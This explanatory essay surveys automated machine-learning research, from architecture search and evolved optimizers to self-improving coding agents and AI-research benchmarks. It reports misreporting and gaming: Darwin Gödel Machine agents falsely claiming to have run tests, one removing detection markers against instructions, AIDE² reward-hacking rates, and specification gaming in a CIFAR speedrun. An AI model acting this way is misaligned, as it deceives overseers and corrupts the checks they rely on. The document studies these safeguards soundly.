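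One test case is parity, which asks whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1. If the inputs are random and a learner has identified all but one of the relevant inputs, its predictions are still right only half the time, so it gets no sign that it is close. With text, a model that has learned only which words are common already predicts better than chance, and learning grammar improves its predictions further. This structure, in which partial knowledge improves predictions, probably explains part of the success of gradient descent, but there is no complete theory of which real tasks have enough of it.

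### What training costs compared with use

By a common rule of thumb, generating text with a language model takes 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), one multiplication and one addition. Training takes 6 operations per weight for each token of training text, because it does the same 2 operations and then about 4 more to calculate how to change the weights.

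A model with 10¹¹ weights trained on 10¹³ tokens therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it generates. Training takes as many operations as generating 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. The number of weights cancels out, so by this rule generation always matches training once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Blind search would take far more operations than training, because even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible models.

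The final training run is also only part of the search. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. By these estimates, the whole search cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. The ratio may be smaller when measured in arithmetic operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

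A developer that copies what already works should be able to skip some experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether it is right.

A program found by one search can be used many times. A billion users would reach the example's 30 billion answers after 30 each. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and development, which corresponds to the search here, and serving around a billion users.

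The same arithmetic applies when an AI system helps to design its successor. Suppose the model in the example generated 10¹² tokens of reasoning, roughly the length of ten million books, about a successor of the same size. That would take only a thirtieth of the computation needed to train the successor once. Reasoning about designs therefore takes much less computation than testing them at full scale, and it saves the most computation when it reduces the number of large training runs.

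## Automated machine learning before language models

Before language models could reason about a design, computers searched for better neural networks by building candidates and testing them. This field is called automated machine learning, or AutoML, and its best-known branch is neural architecture search. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which.

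### The first large search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts: the search space, which is the set of possible architectures; the search method, which picks which of them to try; and the evaluation method, which scores them.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. They searched among convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. A second network, the controller, chose each layer's filter height and width, its number of filters and which earlier layers it took input from, one choice at a time. To score a candidate, Zoph and Le trained it on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on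 5,000 others. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller so that choices that had led to high accuracy became more likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), which took two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. One variant of DenseNet, a similar network designed by people, misclassified 3.74%, and another misclassified 3.46%.

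People did some of the designing during the search too. Zoph and Le placed two layers that shrink the image at fixed positions, and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers. The resulting network had an error rate of 4.47%, which they reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. When the controller chose where to shrink the image, the error rate was 6.01%. That was worse than the 5.50% it reached with no shrinking, even though the wider search space still included networks without shrinking.

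The same method also designed a recurrent cell, the repeated unit of a network that reads text word by word. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, this cell lowered the best perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) By 2019, people had brought the LSTM, an older hand-designed cell, to 57.3 with better training and fewer than half as many weights.

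### Cheaper searches

Most of the computation went into training every candidate from scratch and then discarding its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps one pool of weights for all candidates. If two candidates use the same operation in the same place, they use the same weights for it, so a new candidate starts out partly trained. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, while an earlier one had used 450 GPUs for three to four days. Sharing weights makes the candidates' scores less reliable because, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out, no architecture can reach its best performance with weights it shares with others. The search therefore retrains the architecture it selects from scratch.

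*DARTS* (2018) removed the controller. Where a network could use one of several operations, DARTS computes a weighted mixture of all of them. The mixture weights are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them, alternating with updates to the network's own weights. At the end, the search keeps the operation with the largest weight in each place. DARTS found a network with an average error rate of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 in about 5 GPU-days. AmoebaNet-B had an error rate of 2.55% but took 3,150 GPU-days to find.

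DARTS designs only small cells, which a fixed template stacks into the full network (*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, 2019). Researchers still use the DARTS search space. A search in it with *CARL* (2025), a method that predicts how well an architecture will perform, takes a quarter of a GPU-day.

### Comparisons with random choice

A low error rate does not show how much the search method contributed, because a network chosen at random from the same search space might do as well. Earlier papers had compared ENAS with only one random network, and DARTS with only 8 or 24. Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the same search space as DARTS and gave it about as much computing time.

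One of the two versions tested trains hundreds of random networks briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long and repeats the process. The other trains a shared pool of weights on randomly chosen networks, uses those weights to score thousands more networks and retrains the best.

| Search method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as first reported with DARTS | 3.29% | 59.4 |
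| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

The differences among the last three rows are small compared with how much results vary by chance between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search on Penn Treebank with different random numbers, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also found that none of 12 recent papers on new search methods provided enough information for others to reproduce the results exactly.

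In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight architecture search methods with random selection. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space, trained them with its training recipe, and compared their average accuracy with that of eight architectures the method had found. They repeated this on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the architectures found by search did worse than the random ones. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

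To find out where the accuracy came from, Yang and colleagues then trained random architectures from the DARTS search space with ten training recipes. The best recipe, which included altering the training images and training for longer, beat the simplest by more than three percentage points. Under a single recipe, 214 random architectures all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even replacing the operations with deliberately inferior ones lowered the scores by only 0.18 points. People had therefore done most of the designing when they created the search space and the training recipe, leaving little for a search to improve.

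Some search methods have still outperformed random search. Zoph and Le's controller did so on Penn Treebank, where the search space was different. On another standard space, CARL found a top network after testing a sixth as many candidates as random search.

### Searched Transformers

The Evolved Transformer of 2019 applied architecture search to the transformer. It used an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and discards others. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the search space as specially designed to combine convolution with attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating words to each other. According to *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the resulting design scored 29.8 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match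 human ones. A standard transformer scored 29.2, and the best of a set of randomly searched variants scored 29.7.

The search used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) adapted DARTS to the same problem for about $1,250 a run, and the resulting design did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

A larger gain came from *Primer* (2021), a transformer for language modelling found by automated search, which needed less than half the computation to reach the same quality. The paper then tested the changes separately and recommended the two that helped most reliably: squaring the output of one function and adding a small convolution to the attention mechanism.

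Many changes that help in one setting fail in another. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that many published changes to the Transformer gave no improvement in a common setup. A follow-up, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), tested 20 newer ones on models with 1.2 billion weights. Only two gave gains that held up after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those made training break down in all three runs at 3 billion weights. A search that scores candidates on small models can easily select a change that fails on larger ones.

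### Building in less by hand

A natural way to test whether a search space is full of good designs because people put them there is to remove the components people designed. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave their search 65 mathematical operations, none beyond high-school level, and no concept of a neural network or a gradient. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The search began with empty programs, and evolution inserted, deleted or altered instructions at random.

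Good programs are very rare in such a space. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and only the necessary operations were allowed, only about one random program in ten million was good enough. Real and colleagues could search for such programs only because they trained candidates on tiny problems, so one processor core could test thousands a second. Fully training a CIFAR-10 network from the DARTS space took about four GPU-hours, so training ten million would take more than 4,500 GPU-years.

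Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line problem, and its advantage grew on harder problems. For a test on data produced by small neural networks, Real and colleagues limited the search to the operations a two-layer network needs. Random search found no solution, while evolution rediscovered the two-layer network and backpropagation, the calculation that gradient descent uses to work out how each weight affects the error. With the longer list of operations, the best evolved program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.06% accuracy. A hand-designed two-layer network reached 82.22% after tuning that used as much computation as the whole search.

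The two-layer network used for comparison is weak by modern standards. The search could not easily have found a stronger model, because its programs had no convolutions or loops and had to process one example at a time. Real and colleagues also had to interpret the evolved code by hand before they could tune it for new tasks. Their result shows that a machine can find a learning method without being given one, but not that it can go on to find the best current methods.

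### Lion

A search that starts from good human work can get further. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They started from AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer, and let the search use 45 mathematical functions. When they tried two million random programs instead, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

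Evolution led to an optimizer called Lion. For each weight, it calculates

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

where g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past ones. The weight then moves by a fixed amount in the direction that u gives, apart from a small adjustment that keeps weights from growing too large. AdamW, by contrast, takes steps of different sizes for different weights and has to store a second running average to do so.

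The search used about 3,000 TPU-days. Each candidate optimizer trained a small model for up to 20 minutes, and the result served as a proxy score for the optimizer's quality. The intended training runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. In half of 50 searches, performance on larger models began to fall early while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers therefore tested promising candidates on models 10 and then 100 times larger. They also simplified the winner by hand, for instance by removing an arcsine that had no effect on quality.

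Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and cut the computation for pre-training others by up to a factor of five. On the largest language dataset, it predicted text no better than the existing optimizer. Its central idea had already appeared in signSGD, a hand-designed optimizer that used only the signs of gradients. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a later evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, using training runs of just 500 steps.

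This method is hard to use when scoring each program takes a lot of compute. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left it out of its experiments because each of Lion's searches evaluated about 30,000 programs, and in reinforcement learning a single evaluation usually requires a compute-intensive simulation. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve have a language model propose the changes instead of making them at random.

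### Learned optimizers

An optimizer can also be a neural network. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained one that reads gradients and outputs weight changes. They used it to train a very large number of small models and adjusted it to lower those models' final errors. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, some 40 times as many chip-days as the search for Lion.

VeLO trained faster than Adam, a standard optimizer, with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It needed no tuning, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that it must be given the planned number of training steps in advance. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of the models it had learned from were even a twentieth of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than an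 untuned hand-designed optimizer.

### Whether the searcher improved

From Zoph and Le's controller to VeLO, automated systems found better designs within search spaces that people had defined, using scores that took little enough computation to calculate thousands of times. These designs did not improve the next search. Zoph and Le's controller learned during a run which networks scored well, but the networks it produced could only classify images or predict text. Human researchers invented weight sharing, which cut the computation needed for searching a thousandfold.

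VeLO was different because it was a neural network that trained other neural networks, so in principle it might train a better version of itself. Metz and colleagues tried this on about 4,000 machines. The new optimizer improved at first, but training became unstable after about 500 steps and failed. VeLO successfully trained an older, simpler learned optimizer, which matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks but did not surpass it. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from.

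## Language models that propose algorithms, architectures and their own code

The searches that produced AutoML-Zero's programs and the Lion optimizer changed code at random, so nearly all their candidates were useless. A language model trained on a large amount of code proposes more useful changes. By 2022, researchers had begun replacing the random changes with a model's proposals while keeping the rest of the evolutionary search.

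The search keeps an archive of programs and their scores. At each step, it picks a few good programs, gives them to the language model and asks for a better version. An evaluator program runs the new version and scores it. If the new version scores well enough, or is different enough from the others, it joins the archive and the model can build on it later. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so progress accumulates in the archive.

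### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in December 2023. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three possible values per coordinate so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). People wrote a program that went through the points in some order and added each one that did not complete a line. The language model rewrote only the short function that decided the order. In eight dimensions, one version of this function led to a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

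Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check a set of 512 points in a fraction of a second by looking up the third point for each of its 130,816 pairs. This speed made it practical for FunSearch to generate millions of programs, even though most of them were worthless.

AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, uses stronger models and can rewrite whole programs rather than just one short function. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that a person also writes the task instructions and a first version of the program.

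AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). It also sped up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that part of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the code took about 5% of the training time. Speeding it up cannot save more than that, so repeated gains require finding new parts of the system to improve.

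By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). One of its circuit designs went into the chips. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

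The time saved on the search does not include the time people spend setting it up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months finding which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions, because many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw its output.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which keeps several separate populations of programs, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. It also beat the open systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same settings and budget. The basic method therefore works outside Google and with models whose weights are public.

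### ASI-ARCH

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues applied the method to designing language models. Their system, ASI-ARCH, searched for better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. One language model proposed changes to an existing design, another wrote and debugged the code, and a third analysed the results. ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers reported 106 architectures that outperformed the best existing linear-attention designs. Most of the search used models with about 20 million weights, and the later tests used models with up to 340 million.

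The paper's title called this an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and the paper claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery. Its evidence was that the total number of successful architectures rose in a straight line with computing time. But any search that succeeds at a steady rate, even a random search, produces a straight line. The count also does not show that each architecture improved on the last, since all 106 could be small variations that beat the same baseline by similar amounts.

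ASI-ARCH's score combined training results with ratings from a language model, so a design could gain points by looking original. Measuring how much the language model's choices contributed would require a comparison with randomly chosen variants, like the comparisons Li and Talwalkar ran for earlier searches. ASI-ARCH tested its designs only on small models, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

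### Models that train other models

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is one of the simplest of these loops. A coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. The agent can run about a hundred experiments overnight. It keeps only the current best version of the code rather than a large archive.

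The user writes the agent's instructions and limits what it can edit. The experiments in *research loops and self-improvement*, which were inspired by autoresearch, divide the code into files the agent can change and files it can't. The agent can't change, for example, the file that calculates the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. An agent that could edit this file could lower the loss without improving the model.

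Autoresearch has since become a benchmark. The startup Recursive Superintelligence reported record results on three tests, including Autoresearch and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*. Amazon, which supplies the startup with computing power, says the startup's system beat a record that people had set over two years on a public leaderboard. These contests have a clear score and let the system build on years of published human attempts.

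Another approach is to train a model specifically for this work. *Frontis-MA1*, a model with 35 billion weights, was trained to do machine-learning engineering. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data-science competitions, it won medals in 60.6% of attempts, up from 39.4% for the model it was trained from. A better search program around it raised this to 71.2%. On a separate set of scientific problems, it matched the best known result 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model using the same search program. People designed the training that made Frontis-MA1 better than its predecessor at building machine-learning systems.

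Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested a method in which a single model designs a team of copies of itself, assigns them roles, judges their work and improves the arrangement. The model then trains on records of the team's work, and the new model repeats the process. After two rounds, a model with 27 billion weights achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per output token on four open-ended benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the answers get better or shorter. Tang argues that each improved model is a better designer and judge for the next round, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue.

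### The Darwin Gödel Machine

So far, these systems mostly improve something other than the program that runs the search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The DGM uses a test instead of a proof.

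The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the DGM picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then had to solve coding tasks. The archive kept every agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

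Zhang and colleagues saved computation by testing new agents on ten tasks first, then on 50 more if they passed. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects, they tested only the most promising agents on a total of 200 tasks. A single run took about two weeks.

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, the success rate went up from 14.2% to 30.7%. A 50% score on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain the increase on SWE-bench. The best agents edited individual lines instead of whole files, kept a record of earlier attempts, and made several attempts before using a language model to choose the best. Part of the gain therefore probably came from using more computation on each task.

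The language model never changed. The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. It raised o3-mini's score on SWE-bench from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. With the original scaffold, the newer Claude model had done no better than the older one, so in this case the scaffold had limited the model's performance. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, where its score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

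Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with one part removed at a time. In one version, the first agent made all the changes, so later agents improved at coding but made none of the changes themselves. Progress was quick at first but soon slowed. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents, at least for the kind of changes that the DGM could make. In the other version, there was no archive and each agent modified only the latest working one, so a single bad change made further progress harder. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

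In both reduced versions and in the full DGM, people set fixed rules for choosing parents and deciding which agents to keep. Zhang and colleagues also assume that agents that do better on coding tests are better at modifying themselves. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but fixing a known bug is different from deciding what to improve.

The DGM's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for avoiding such false claims, which a program detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the program could no longer detect the false claims. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) concludes from this and similar cases that hidden tests prevent cheating better than instructions do.

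### Related self-modifying agents

Other agents have made similar gains. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a rise from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while solving a problem, without a separate search beforehand.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents. Because an agent's own score may not predict how well its descendants perform, the search estimates its promise from the results of all of them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better results than earlier self-improving coding agents with less computing time. Its best agent evolved with the small model GPT-5 mini and matched the best officially checked results on another version of SWE-bench when running on GPT-5.

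Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports gains from this approach in several domains. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, also from 2026, evolves the evaluators together with the agents they score. That may keep the tests difficult as the agents improve, but it makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

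### AIDE²

AIDE² comes from the startup Weco AI, which first reported on it in July 2026 and published a fuller paper in September. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program for some task, such as training a model to make predictions. The agent builds a tree of candidate programs by drafting new ones, fixing bugs and refining the best. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the new agent does better on a set of tasks.

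In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) guarded against two easy ways to raise the score. Every research agent got the same dollar budget for each task, so it could not gain by using more computation. Each task also had a public score, which guided the agent's work, and a private score from data the agent never saw. The loop kept or rejected each rewrite of the agent based on its average private score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that selected agents by public score would have accepted them.

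In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger and more expensive model than Gemini 3 Flash, which the research agents used. Weco could afford this because testing a rewrite cost much more than proposing it.

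The final agent split its work among five strategies, from cautious changes to aggressive rewrites, rather than always refining the highest-scoring program as before. Every five steps, it applied a different strategy to the best program so far. It also gave the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of some runs and left money for more attempts. Some of the new code had no effect. Srikanth and colleagues found that one rule, meant to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck, never changed which program the agent chose.

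Because AIDE² selected the best of many noisy results, some of the increase in its own score could be luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, MLE-Bench of data-science competitions and FML-Bench of machine-learning research problems. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, agents try to improve a weather model. The table gives each average with its standard error.

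| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Final AIDE² agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent. Its advantage over the human-designed agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where that agent was a weak baseline because it did no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about the size of the noise or smaller. The weather result looks large but comes from one task with three runs per agent.

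The new scaffold also helped when Srikanth and colleagues replaced the language model. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the new scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold made no clear difference for Fable 5.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Agents had to speed up pieces of GPU code, which the researchers then put into complete training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code crashed there or lost more than half of its measured speed-up. This measure also includes code that failed to transfer for reasons other than reward hacking. They counted 55% of the starting agent's 38 cases, 32% of the final agent's and 39% of the human-designed agent's. The last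 two figures differ by only three cases. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July report, instead gives 63%, 34% and 42%, which show the same pattern.

In one case, a faulty scoring program marked every test as failed whenever a single test crashed. The final agent included a patch that fixed this. The fix was legitimate, but code from the self-improvement loop had changed how the system scored its own work.

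In the main run, the outer agent was always the one Weco's staff had designed. To test whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first half of that run in the outer loop. Weco calls this the ignition test, because self-improvement could accelerate only if improved agents were better at finding the next improvement. Three runs with the improved agent and three with the human-designed one, all starting from the same research agent, had average final scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. More runs could settle the question, but Srikanth and colleagues considered them too expensive.

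### What each loop could change

| System | Who chose the goal | Who wrote the score | What could change | Was the improved system better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Researchers | Researchers | One short function | No, its products were solutions to other problems |
| AlphaEvolve | Users | Usually the users | The program that the user supplied | Only indirectly, by making Gemini's training 1% shorter |
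| ASI-ARCH | Researchers | Researchers, with ratings from a language model | The architecture of small language models | No, the new models did not run the search |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy or the user | Karpathy or the user | The training code of a small language model | No, the trained model did not run the search |
| Tang's method | Tang | The model judged its own work during the search | The team's design and the model's weights | Tang argues that it was, after two rounds |
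| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | The makers of the coding tests | The agent's scaffold | Probably, since progress slowed when the first agent made all the changes |
| AIDE² | Weco | Weco | The research agent's scaffold | Unclear after three runs with each outer agent |

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They found that the part that proposes improvements is almost always a fixed program, and that 69% of the systems judge success by something a computer can check, such as a set of tests or a known answer.

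Tan and colleagues then looked at 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. Of these, 53 checked their results by running tests, using a simulation or reproducing a known result. One loop, in robotics, relied on physical experiments, and another, for a narrow legal task, relied on expert judgement. The number of loops more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the new ones relied on experiments or expert judgement. Current models do about as well on exam questions in law, history and economics as in some of the fields where loops exist. This suggests that the lack of an automatic check, more than the models' lack of knowledge, has kept loops out of such fields.

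## AI agents on open-ended AI research

Much of AI research also lacks an automatic check. Someone has to choose a question, decide which experiments would answer it and work out what the results mean. Recent tests of how well agents do this work gave very different results. In one, a model did better than the best human experts, and in another, experts rejected everything the agents produced.

### RE-Bench

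METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts. It has seven research-engineering problems, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. Each problem comes with a working but poor starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a scoring scale on which the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above 0 in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

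METR compared AI agents with human experts under different time limits. Both could divide their time among several attempts, and only the best attempt counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but people gained more from extra time.

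Those agents used 2024 models, and agents have since beaten experts on several tests of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as speeding up the training of small language models and using weak models to train stronger ones. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cut the record time for training a CIFAR-10 classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. People had to regrade its solution because some of the apparent speed-up came from exploiting the rules of the task.

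Time limits still affect how models rank. AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, measures progress over 24 hours. *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that GPT-6 Astra led for most of that time and that Fable overtook it near the very end.

In all these tests, people chose the problem and wrote the score, so an agent can do well by trial and error.

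### TasteVal

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design and interpret experiments when someone else has picked the problem.

The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The model never writes code for the experiments, and the coding agent always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't gain an advantage by being a better programmer. Human experts worked through the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours of real time.

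The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data for a language model, predicting people's preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions do not end up in training data. During an attempt, the researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a hidden set.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in the relevant areas and paid them to read the literature for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

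The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the number of GPU-hours the best expert's experiments need to reach a given score, divided by the number the model's experiments need. The comparison uses the expert's final score, or the model's own final score if the model never reaches the expert's. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model takes 40 GPU-hours to reach a final score that the expert reached in 4, the multiplier is 0.1.

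Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multipliers often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its average covers the other seven. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. This measures growth in the computation that models save rather than improvement in their final results. Final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. The difference probably arises because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in far less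 time without finishing much higher.

Models were still worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, those experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the models' solutions by novelty. Most applied a known recipe or combined known methods, and some changed a known method. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' solutions, so this result is not evidence of a difference between models and people. Perhaps a task with 40 GPU-hours and a clear score gives researchers little reason to invent anything.

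Predicting results is another part of designing experiments, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best prediction that random variation allows.

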